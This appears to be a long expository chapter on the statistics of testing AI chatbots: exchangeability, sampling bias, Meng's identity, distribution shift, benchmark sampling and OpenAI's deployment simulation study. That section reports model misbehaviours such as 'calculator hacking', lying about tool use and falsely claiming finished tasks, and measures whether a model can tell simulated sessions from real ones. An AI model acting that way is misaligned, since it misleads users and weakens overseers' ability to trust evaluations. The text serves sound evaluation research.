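The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti asked whether shuffling the cases would change the probabilities a person assigns to the results, which let him avoid asking which class a case belongs to. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, call a set of cases *exchangeable* if reordering them doesn't change the probability a person gives to any combination of results. For the chatbot, this means that before the test, the evaluator considers a failure on case 7 alone exactly as probable as a failure on case 212 alone.

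An evaluator who knows that the first 40 of 300 cases are weekend questions, and expects those to be harder, cannot judge all 300 to be exchangeable. The evaluator may still judge the 40 weekend questions to be exchangeable with one another, and the other 260 likewise. Lindley and Novick call this conditional exchangeability.

Cases can differ and still be exchangeable, as long as the evaluator cannot tell in advance which are likely to do better or worse. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) reports that in 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether anyone could treat schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. The company knows that some questions are harder than others, but this does not affect exchangeability as long as it cannot say which ones.

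De Finetti proved that exchangeability leads back to the usual calculations. If an endless sequence of passes and failures is exchangeable for someone, that person's probabilities are the same as if the system had a fixed but unknown failure rate θ and each case were an independent trial at that rate. The probability of any particular pattern with *k* failures in *n* cases is

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *f*(θ) dθ, integrating from 0 to 1,

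where *f*(θ) describes the person's uncertainty about the failure rate. This is the prior from the previous section. An evaluator who judges the cases exchangeable can therefore use the Bayesian formulas without any random draw. They also apply to the next customer's question, but only if the evaluator judges that question exchangeable with the ones already tested.

How much the evaluator learns still depends on prior knowledge. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, compares 20 births in a maternity unit, all boys, with 20 tosses of a thumb tack that all land point up. The next baby has only a little over a 51% chance of being a boy, because the long-run share of boys is well known, while the next tack has close to a 100% chance of landing point up.

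The same numbers can even support opposite decisions. In an example from Lindley and Novick, 50% of 40 treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of 40 untreated ones. But among the men, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recovered, and among the women, 20% and 30% did. The treated patients did better overall only because most of them were men, who recovered more often with or without the treatment, so a new patient should refuse it.

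Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to plants. The treated patients become a white variety and the untreated ones a black variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. A farmer should now choose the white variety, even though it yields less among tall plants and among short ones. The variety may influence a plant's height, whereas a treatment does not influence a patient's sex. A new white plant is therefore exchangeable with the earlier white plants, but a new patient is not exchangeable with a treated group in which most patients were men.

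Lindley acknowledges that exchangeability is a personal judgement, so two people may analyse the same results differently. For example, a developer could judge last month's questions exchangeable with next month's and a regulator could disagree, without either making a mathematical error.

### Is it enough to know of no bias?

The philosophers Donald Williams (1947) and David Stove (1986) argued that people can reason from samples without first establishing that the samples are random. They wanted to answer David Hume, who had argued that nobody can justify inferences from observed to unobserved cases without assuming what needs to be proved. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) restates and defends their argument.

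The argument for generalising from a sample starts from the premise that most large subsets of a population have nearly the same proportions as the whole. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens has seen one such subset of all ravens, so it probably resembles the population too. If 95% of the observed ravens are black, then probably about 95% of all ravens are black.

Critics, including Alice Ambrose and Frederick Will in 1948, replied that the number of matching subsets does not show how likely an observer is to get one. In 1987, M. B. Brown added that any evidence that our sampling is fair would itself depend on induction. That same year, Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are white but live in remote regions where people seldom see them. Most large subsets of ravens would still be representative, but observers would be unlikely to get one.

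Campbell and Franklin give the example of a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. A person who takes out a ball can be 99% confident that it will be red, without knowing that the draw is random. Even someone who always picks ball number 85 can be 99% confident, as long as they have no reason to think that this ball is not red. The same is true if a dog fetches the ball, unless its owner knows that someone has trained it to avoid red balls. The possibility of such training does not matter, because someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid any other colour.

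Campbell and Franklin describe another barrel, in which a third of the balls are blue, a third yellow and a third black. Someone who scoops 1,000 balls from the top should expect roughly a third of each colour, but should revise that expectation if a reliable person who has looked inside reports that the top layer is mostly blue. Campbell and Franklin conclude that an observer needs only to have no reason to think a sample biased, not to know that it is unbiased. They add that their critics argue the same way about random samples, reasoning that most samples of a certain kind match the population, this is a sample of that kind, and so it probably matches.

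The two arguments have the same form, but "most" means something different in each. For a random method, it refers to how often the method delivers a matching sample, whereas in the Williams-Stove argument it refers to how many matching subsets exist, and an actual method may only ever select a few of them. The observer can turn the number of subsets into a probability only by treating every subset as equally likely, on the grounds that no evidence favours any of them. Campbell and Franklin accept this, since they mean probability relative to what the observer knows. The critics think ignorance cannot justify such a probability.

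The dispute matters less for testing than for the problem of induction, because evaluators usually have reasons to suspect bias. Campbell and Franklin say that a physicist who measures the specific gravity of a new substance doesn't need to repeat the measurement around the world. But pollsters must sample from many suburbs because they know that suburbs vote differently. Customers' questions are more like votes than specific gravities, because they vary with the day and the news.

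Campbell and Franklin also discuss an example from Bipin Indurkhya, in which a person inside a sealed room passes out balls one at a time through a slot. Of the first 3,000 balls, 95% are black. They agree that the observer should hesitate to draw conclusions about the million balls in the room, because the person may want to mislead or may be handing out the nearest ones. An evaluator who receives 300 transcripts that the developer selected is in much the same position.

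John Norton requires more than the absence of suspicion. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021), he argues that an induction is good because of facts about its particular subject, not because of its general form. Marie Curie could infer the crystal form of radium chloride from her own samples because of background facts about crystals. Anyone who uses probabilities must likewise show that the facts of the case justify doing so. In a later book, Norton adds that the supporting facts must be true, and that relying on a false one is the inductive equivalent of a logical fallacy.

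Suppose the careless tester does not know that the log is sorted by time. On Campbell and Franklin's view, the tester can reasonably claim a failure rate of at most 1% until someone points out the ordering. On Norton's view, the claim never had any support if the top of the log was unlike the rest. Campbell and Franklin judge whether the tester reasoned well from the available information, while Norton judges whether the conclusion had a sound basis, which is what customers who rely on a published claim need. Testers also have little incentive to find out how their logs are sorted if they are only required not to suspect a problem.

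### When a random draw turns out odd

A properly random draw can still produce a strange sample. Suppose all 300 questions come from one weekend, which supplied 5% of the log. The probability of this is less than 1 in 10³⁹⁰, so the evaluator should check the selection program for a fault before attributing the result to chance. Even if the program is working correctly, the sample contains no direct evidence about the other days. The colleague whose generator picked the top of the log has the same problem, and should not extend the result to the whole month.

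Milder imbalances are common. If weekends supply 20% of the log, a random sample of 300 questions should contain about 60 from weekends. Fewer than one in 400 such samples would have as few as 40, but questions differ in so many ways that most samples will be unusual in some respect.

Suppose the chatbot fails on 8 of the 40 weekend questions and 13 of the other 260, which is 20% and 5%. The overall failure share in the sample is 21/300, or 7%. If the evaluator instead weights the two groups by their shares of the log, the estimate is

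0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

The 8% is the better estimate because the evaluator knows the sample contains too few of the harder questions. Statisticians call this correction post-stratification.

If the sample contains no failures, there is nothing to reweight, but the upper limit on the failure rate changes. A chatbot that fails on 7.2% of weekend questions, and on no others, has an overall failure rate of 1.44% and a 5% chance of answering 40 weekend questions without a failure. Because the sample contains only 40 weekend questions, the company can claim only a limit of 1.44%, instead of the usual 0.99%. The 0.99% limit is wrong for at most 5% of all random samples, but it can be wrong more often among those with only 40 weekend questions. Brewer points out that someone who recognises that a sample is atypical can sometimes tell that the probability that its 95% interval contains the true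 value is not 95%.

The company can avoid this imbalance by *stratifying*, which here means drawing exactly 60 questions at random from the weekends and 240 from the other days. If the failure rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chatbot passes with probability

(1 − *p*₁)⁶⁰ × (1 − *p*₂)²⁴⁰.

For any given overall failure rate *p* = 0.2*p*₁ + 0.8*p*₂, the probability of seeing no failures is largest when the two rates are equal, where it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The limit of 0.99% therefore holds however the failures divide between weekends and other days.

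Another remedy is to inspect the draw and repeat it if it looks odd. Lindley says that experimenters do this in practice: if random allocation put all the men of one blood type in the treated group and all those of another in the untreated group, they would allocate the patients again. An evaluator can do the same before running the chatbot, but redrawing changes the chances of selection, so the simple formulas no longer apply exactly. Redrawing after seeing the failures would be much worse. Brewer describes a more systematic alternative, the cube method, which selects at random from the samples that are balanced on chosen features.

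None of these methods can use everything known about a case. Each added feature divides the sample into smaller groups, until every case is in a group of its own and there is nothing to average. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* criticises theories like Kyburg's on the related ground that often no single class captures all the relevant information. The evaluator has to judge which features are likely to affect failures and ignore the rest.

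### Basu's elephant and ignorable selection

The chances of selection can mislead an analyst. *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) describes a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing just one. Records from three years ago show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says that this is still true. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample, so they compromise by giving Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900.

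The draw selects Sambo, as expected. The statistician now insists on the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, a standard formula that here divides the selected animal's weight by the animal's chance of selection. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the herd's estimated weight is 4/0.99, or about 4.04 tonnes. If the draw had selected Jumbo, a large elephant of, say, 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 29,400 tonnes.

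The formula is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws, weighted by their chances, equals the true total. When the analyst multiplies each estimate by that elephant's chance of selection, the chances cancel, and the results add up to the herd's total weight. For a herd of 200 tonnes, the average estimate is 200 tonnes, although no single draw gives an estimate close to that. The owner weighs only one elephant, so he needs a good estimate from that draw.

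Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe a reply by the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, who used the old records in the calculation. Suppose the herd weighed 180 tonnes three years ago and Sambo has since grown from 3.6 to 4 tonnes. The estimate for the herd is then 180 × 4/3.6, or 200 tonnes. If Jumbo has grown from 5.4 to 6 tonnes, weighing Jumbo also gives 200 tonnes. With only one elephant in the sample, the chances of selection cancel out of Hájek's formula. Basu's story is therefore an argument against ignoring what is known about the elephants, not against random selection.

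The statistician Donald Rubin worked out in the 1970s when an analyst may leave the selection process out of the calculation. For testing, let *S* mean that a case enters the sample, *F* that the system fails on it, and *x* everything that the evaluator has recorded about the case and will use in the analysis. By the rules of probability,

P(*F* | *S*, *x*) = P(*F* | *x*) × P(*S* | *F*, *x*) / P(*S* | *x*).

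If cases with the same recorded features are equally likely to enter the sample whether or not the system fails on them, the last two terms cancel. The failure rate among sampled cases with those features is then the same as among all cases with those features. Rubin called such selection *ignorable*. (For a full Bayesian analysis, he also required that the selection rule carry no further information about the failure rate.)

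A company that deliberately tests extra weekend questions can ignore how it selected them if it analyses weekends separately. But if customers' complaints determined which conversations entered the sample, it cannot ignore the selection, because customers complain more about bad answers. An unrecorded feature biases the estimate only if it affects both selection and failure, as Lindley shows for medical trials. If customers on mobile phones are more likely to enter the sample, but the chatbot answers them as well as it answers other customers, the estimate is unaffected.

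### What a randomiser adds

Without a random draw, the evaluator has to argue that selection is ignorable, which requires thinking of every feature that might be connected with both selection and failure. A random-number generator makes this argument unnecessary because it gives a question the same chance of selection whether or not the chatbot will fail on it. It therefore protects against biases that nobody has suspected.

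Campbell and Franklin think that randomising makes sense only for factors that someone has reason to suspect. In crop trials, experimenters assign seeds to plots at random because they know that soil fertility varies across a field. They don't randomise for the colour of the seed packets, and they couldn't randomise for every conceivable factor. This is a reasonable point about experiments, but a single random draw from a log guards against bias from all the features of the questions at once, with almost no effort. However, if one seed variety in a crop trial always comes in a red packet, assigning the plots at random will not separate the packet's effect from the seed's. Similarly, drawing questions at random does not remove the effect of anything that all 300 tests share, such as the server or a reviewer who is too lenient.

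Lindley argues that in principle a random choice can never be better than the best deliberate one. Someone who could calculate the value of every possible sample should take the most informative one. But Lindley concedes that the calculation would be complicated and that small changes in the judgements behind it might change the result. He thinks the selection needs to be *haphazard*, meaning unlikely to be connected with any relevant feature, and that random numbers are a convenient way to achieve this.

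The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes it as widely accepted that random sampling does not need genuine chance, although chance can help. Most computer programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. These numbers work as long as they have no connection with the questions on which the chatbot fails. According to Mayo, Peirce admitted that a person who draws at random knows only that he tried to follow a rule, and that some devil could be interfering. But such a devil would equally spoil predictions about card games, which people make anyway.

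A fixed calculation also lets outsiders repeat the selection and check it. But a company could cheat by trying many seeds and keeping one that picks easy questions. To prevent this, the company and a regulator could agree to use the winning numbers of a public lottery as the seed, drawn after the company has submitted the chatbot and the log.

Such a public draw also lets people with different knowledge accept the same claim. If the company tested the top of the log, a manager who didn't know about the late delivery might find the sample convincing, while a colleague in the warehouse would not. Before a random draw, neither of them knows anything that makes one set of 300 questions more likely to be chosen than another, so they can agree on the 95%. They may disagree again once they see the selected questions, because the colleague may recognise an imbalance that the manager does not. They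 can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which features to stratify on.

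## Which population does the sample represent?

Drawing cases at random from the log prevents bias in selecting them, but it doesn't correct for differences between the log and the questions that customers will ask after the release. Let *Q* be the mix of cases from which the evaluator draws the test, and let *P* be the *deployment distribution*, the mix that the system receives in real use. A test on cases from *Q* gives a bound on the failure rate under *Q*, but the company wants to know the failure rate under *P*.

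### From one mix of cases to another

Suppose one question in 1,000 in the log is about a particular heater, and the chatbot gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its failure rate on the log is 0.1%, so a random sample of 300 questions contains no failures 74% of the time. If that happens, the company claims a failure rate of at most 1%, which is true for the log. The next month, the manufacturer recalls the heater and 90% of customers' questions are about it, so the chatbot fails on 90% of questions.

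In Kaur's general version, all the failures lie in one region of the possible inputs, which can be as rare as you like under *Q* but makes up nearly all of *P*. A test of any size on cases from *Q* can then easily contain no failures, even though the system fails almost every time under *P*. Zero failures under *Q* therefore put no limit on the failure rate under *P* unless the evaluator assumes some link between *Q* and *P*.

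One possible link is a cap on how much more common any case can become. If no question is more than *c* times as likely under *P* as under *Q*, the failure rate under *P* is at most *c* times the rate under *Q*, because each failing question counts for at most *c* times as much. Suppose questions about returns make up 5% of the log but will make up 15% in January, and the questions within each topic stay the same. Then *c* is 3, and the company's limit of 1% becomes 3%. The January rate would reach 3% only if the chatbot failed only on questions about returns. For the heater, *c* was 900, which nobody could have known from the log.

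Kaur also compared the wording of two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of almost 0.2 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a result on one may not hold on the other.

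A collection of harmful requests can be expected to read differently from everyday use, and different wording does not by itself mean different failure rates. Kaur adds that real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks may resemble much more closely. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

### The universe behind a benchmark

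Many evaluations use a fixed benchmark instead of a log. A score can then represent either benchmark accuracy, where the population is the benchmark's own questions, or generalized accuracy, where the population is all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) makes this distinction.

Estimates of generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all similar questions, need wider intervals than estimates for a fixed set, because the choice of questions adds a source of chance. Suppose the company keeps its 300 questions as a permanent benchmark and tests the chatbot from the first section, which always fails on 4% of questions and fails half the time on another 2%. If the company only wants the failure rate on these 300 questions, the uncertainty comes entirely from variation in the chatbot's answers, and the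 95% margin after one run is about 0.8 percentage points either way. If it wants the failure rate on all similar questions, the margin must also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and it grows to 2.5 points.

The usual standard error is therefore right for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST found that the relative size of the two sources of chance varies by task. Language models averaged about 83% both on a set of word problems about small tables and on a set of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with a fixed budget would do better to add new questions for the tables, while repeating questions would help more with the arguments.

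Keller and colleagues also tried a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how able each system is. With 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it required further assumptions about how difficulty varies.

All these intervals for generalized accuracy treat the benchmark's questions as a random sample from the wider universe, which they usually are not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. More than half picked at least some questions deliberately to cover a range of tasks, and 46.2% filtered a larger collection by fixed rules. At least 27% used *convenience sampling*, taking whatever was readily available, and 12.3% used nothing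 else. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Convenience sampling can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

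A random sample represents only the list it was drawn from. One benchmark in the review tests how well models rewrite informal text as academic prose, using random passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. Its scores measure performance on informal passages in that database, which may differ from the drafts people would bring to a chatbot.

For most benchmarks, then, generalizing from the questions to the universe requires judging that the two are exchangeable. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify how they chose a benchmark's problems and, if they did not use probability sampling, discuss what this means for their conclusions. An interval for generalized accuracy is still worth reporting. It shows how uncertain the estimate would be if the questions were a random sample, though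 the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### What a small selection bias costs

A company that can't draw a random sample can't rely on a very large one to make up for it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an equation that shows how far off the resulting estimate can be.

Take a population of *N* conversations. For each one, let *y* be 1 if it contains a bad answer and 0 if not, and let *R* be 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of *R* is the share of the population in the sample, *f*. The failure share in the sample is the average of *Ry* over the whole population, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true failure rate gives

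error = avg(*Ry*)/*f* − avg(*y*) = [avg(*Ry*) − avg(*R*) × avg(*y*)] / *f*.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *y*. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1−*f*)), because *R* is 1 for a share *f* of the population and 0 for the rest. Writing σ for the standard deviation of *y* and cancelling gives Meng's identity:

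error = ρ × √((1−*f*)/*f*) × σ.

The identity is exact for any sample, however it was collected, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct. The first factor, ρ, measures how strongly being in the sample is correlated with failing. In a simple random sample, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its typical size is about 1/√*N*, which is 0.0003 for 10 million conversations. The middle factor is small if the sample covers most of the population, and the last is small if the conversations hardly differ in outcome.

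Suppose a large chatbot provider has 10 million conversations and grades the 100,000 in which users pressed a feedback button. If ρ is 0.005, then *f* is 1% and the error is 0.005 × √99, or about 0.05 standard deviations. If 5% of all conversations contain a bad answer, σ is 0.218 and the rate in the sample will be 6.1%. The usual 95% interval for 100,000 cases runs from about 5.9% to 6.2%, well above the true rate. This error comes from a mild bias, in which conversations with a bad answer had a 1.22% chance of entering the sample and the others had a 0.99% chance.

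A simple random sample of *n* cases has a typical error of about σ/√*n*. Setting this equal to the error in the identity and solving for *n* gives the size of a random sample that would have been equally accurate:

*n* ≈ *f*/(1−*f*) × 1/ρ².

Here that is 1/99 × 40,000, or about 400. The provider could have graded 400 random conversations instead of 100,000 and learned the failure rate about as accurately.

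Meng took a correlation of this size from the 2016 US presidential election. He compared a large survey with the actual result and estimated that the correlation between being a Trump voter and reporting it was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because *R* is 1 for everyone in it. Pollsters can work it out after an election, when they learn the true result. The provider could estimate it roughly by also grading a few hundred random conversations, but that might make the other 100,000 unnecessary.

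Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't correct the error either. If conversations with a bad answer remain 1.23 times as likely to enter the sample as the others, the estimate will stay at about 6.1% whether the sample contains 100,000 conversations or a million, and the larger sample will only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate.

For rare failures, even smaller correlations matter. Suppose only 0.1% of the 10 million conversations contain a dangerous answer. If the sample of 100,000 includes none of these, perhaps because users who get dangerous advice rarely notice, ρ is only −0.003. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.003%, but the true rate is more than thirty times as high.

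Kawano and colleagues' experiment on rejected responses shows the same problem in real ratings. In their dataset, PRISM, which has 68,371 responses, the ones that people chose to continue with averaged 81.7 out of 100, and the rejected ones 54.1. Over-selecting rejected responses in a 5% sample produced a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.03 between a response's rating and whether it was selected. By Meng's formula, the roughly 3,400 ratings in that sample estimate the average about as accurately as 60 random ones would. The bias was about as large as in a typical online survey that people volunteer for.

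A standard method has an AI judge score every response in the population, then uses the human ratings in the sample to correct the judge's average. This fails if the sample is biased, because the judge's errors in the sample then differ from its errors elsewhere. In PRISM, people's ratings of chosen and rejected responses differed by about 28 points, but the judge's scores differed by only about 5. The judge therefore missed most of the difference that had biased the sample.

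### Describing use before it happens

New software has no log to sample, so its developers have to describe the deployment distribution before anyone uses the product. John Musa did this with an *operational profile*, which Musa (1999) defines as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In one example, 18% of a telephone system's operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones, and 15% are fax calls. Testers then run each function in proportion to its probability. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommends dividing development work the same way, so that the most-used functions get the most attention.

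A list of functions leaves out the order in which people use them. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a more detailed version, in which the population is every possible scenario of use, weighted by how often it occurs. Developers list the states the system can be in, such as "customer has asked about an order" or "customer has asked for a refund", and estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next. A program can then generate as many random test scenarios as they want.

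A profile also helps when usage changes. Suppose the chatbot fails on 3% of billing questions and 0.5% of all others, and billing questions make up 20% of the total. The overall failure rate is 1%. If billing questions rise to 50%, the company can calculate a new rate of 1.75% without another test. The calculation assumes that billing customers still ask the same kinds of billing questions. This again links *P* to *Q*, but it is a weaker assumption than that nothing has changed.

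Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, doubted that developers could describe usage well enough. Sometimes they can use real data, such as live radar signals or old payroll files. Otherwise they have to guess, and inputs chosen uniformly from all possible inputs look nothing like real radar signals or payrolls. For some programs, Hamlet thought, no distribution describes the usage, because every input is a special case and success on one is no evidence of success on another.

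Hamlet also argued that testers want to sample the parts of a program, any of which may be faulty, but can reach them only through the program's inputs. Earlier routines change an input before it reaches a routine deep inside the program, and thousands of different inputs may arrive there as the same value. Hamlet compared this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet. Someone who draws only silvery balls might conclude that all the balls in the urn are silver, when they are polished steel and brass.

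Hamlet proposed estimating the probability that a program is correct, meaning that it fails on no input, instead of the probability that it fails in use. He borrowed a result from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about how many random draws it takes to discover the kinds of objects in a collection. The two kinds here are successful runs and failures. For a 99% "probability of correctness", Valiant's formula requires about 1,300 independent tests without a failure. Hamlet considered this an advance because it required no assumption about how people would use the program.

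The result is weaker than its name suggests. Valiant's formula guarantees that any kind of object still unseen is probably rare *among the draws*. A program that fails on one input in a billion is incorrect, but it will almost certainly pass 1,300 random tests. The tests support a limit on the failure rate under the distribution the tester used to draw the inputs, so it still matters which population that distribution represents. Hamlet later co-wrote the 1998 comparison of testing methods described above, which judges programs by how often they fail in use.

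Hamlet's point about the magnet does not depend on Valiant's formula. His remedy was to require much stronger evidence, enough to cover failures in every part of the program. By his method, a program with 500 parts would need about 1.5 million tests. He asked who would examine a million results and decide which were correct.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

The developer of a widely used chatbot has both a log of real use and AI models that can grade a million answers. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses both, called *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

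1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have another AI model grade each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools.
5. Use the resulting rates as forecasts, and compare them with the rates in real conversations after the release.

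Each trial is a single response from the new model. The earlier turns come from the old model, so the method doesn't measure how the new model's own answers would affect the rest of the conversation. However, simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early experiments.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). They used only conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, outside programs that use the models, and the coding tool Codex. The remaining conversations represent a large part of ChatGPT use, and the researchers say their forecasts best represent that part.

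For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance. It filed its first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming they would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what would be expected by chance. One reason is that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so assuming no change already gave accurate forecasts for them.

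The second hypothesis was that the simulation would give better forecasts than OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It did (*p* = 0.047), but the team found and corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, and says the result should not count as a confirmation.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in real conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The threshold comes from a calculation like those for the zero-failure test. In 700,000 conversations, a misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times, and the probability that it occurs fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten new kinds, the chance that at least one of them occurs fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The search found nothing new, as predicted. The calculation assumes that the search finds every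 new kind that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is one earlier case, in which the same kind of search on simulated conversations would have caught a new misbehaviour of GPT-5.1 before its release.

The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of change. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and the usual test in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16. The comparison across all cases is fairer for a company deciding on a release, because the company cannot know in advance which rates will change a lot.

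Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

The simulation's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a misbehaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

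To find the cause of such errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, once they were available. Because these conversations matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The original forecast had used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment, so comparing the two runs showed the effect of changing the conversations.

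The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product, and says that it has since fixed this. So even with conversations that represent the deployment well, a test can give the wrong answer because the model behaves differently in it. (The researchers also checked how often the model could tell that it was in a simulation, which a later section covers.)

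The factor of 2.5 is a rare measurement of the link between *Q* and *P*. Changes in what people asked ChatGPT over a few months altered the measured rates, but not by orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model can do something the old one could not, because people will then use it in new ways. Rates also drifted within the life of a single model, typically by more than they differed between successive models, although OpenAI's updates during those months may explain part of the drift. Sampling only the most recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts.

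Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, need a more elaborate test environment. An unreleased model that edits files or sends messages on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past replies, and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing, compared with 11.6% for a simpler version of the simulation.

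### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to a company's logs. The OpenAI team tested whether such evaluators could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their chats. The team drew 100,000 conversations from it at random and had each new model rewrite the last response.

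Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given kind of misbehaviour more often, they were right 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which shows, for example, whether the model knew that a claim was false. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the graders had used that reasoning, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with it and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

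Individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, analysed a slightly larger set of models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an outsider who estimates a rate of 0.01% should allow for a real rate of about 0.1%. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

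OpenAI could measure these errors only because it also had the private conversations. WildChat consists of chats with OpenAI's older models, and the researchers do not know whether it would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. An outsider who uses WildChat to test another company's model has to assume that it would, unless that company makes the same comparison with its own logs and publishes the result.

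## How do related test cases and grading mistakes weaken the evidence?

A sample from the right population can still provide less evidence than you would expect from its size. The formulas so far assume that cases are independent and that the reviewer marks each one correctly. Evaluators often save effort by writing many versions of one question, running the same question repeatedly, or letting a language model do the grading, and each of these shortcuts changes the calculation.

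### The design effect

Suppose the company writes 40 questions and produces 25 versions of each, with different names, products and wording, for a total of 1,000 prompts. If the chatbot misunderstands one version of a question about a split refund, it will probably misunderstand some of the other 24 too, so the company learns less from another version than from a new question.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two cases from the same family, or *cluster*. (Meng's identity used the same letter for a different correlation.) It is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if all members of a family pass or fail together. Score each case 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The total for a family of *m* cases contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m*−1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

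*m*σ² + *m*(*m*−1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m*−1)ρ].

If the families are independent of one another, their variances add up. Dividing by the square of the total number of cases, *n*, gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m*−1)ρ].

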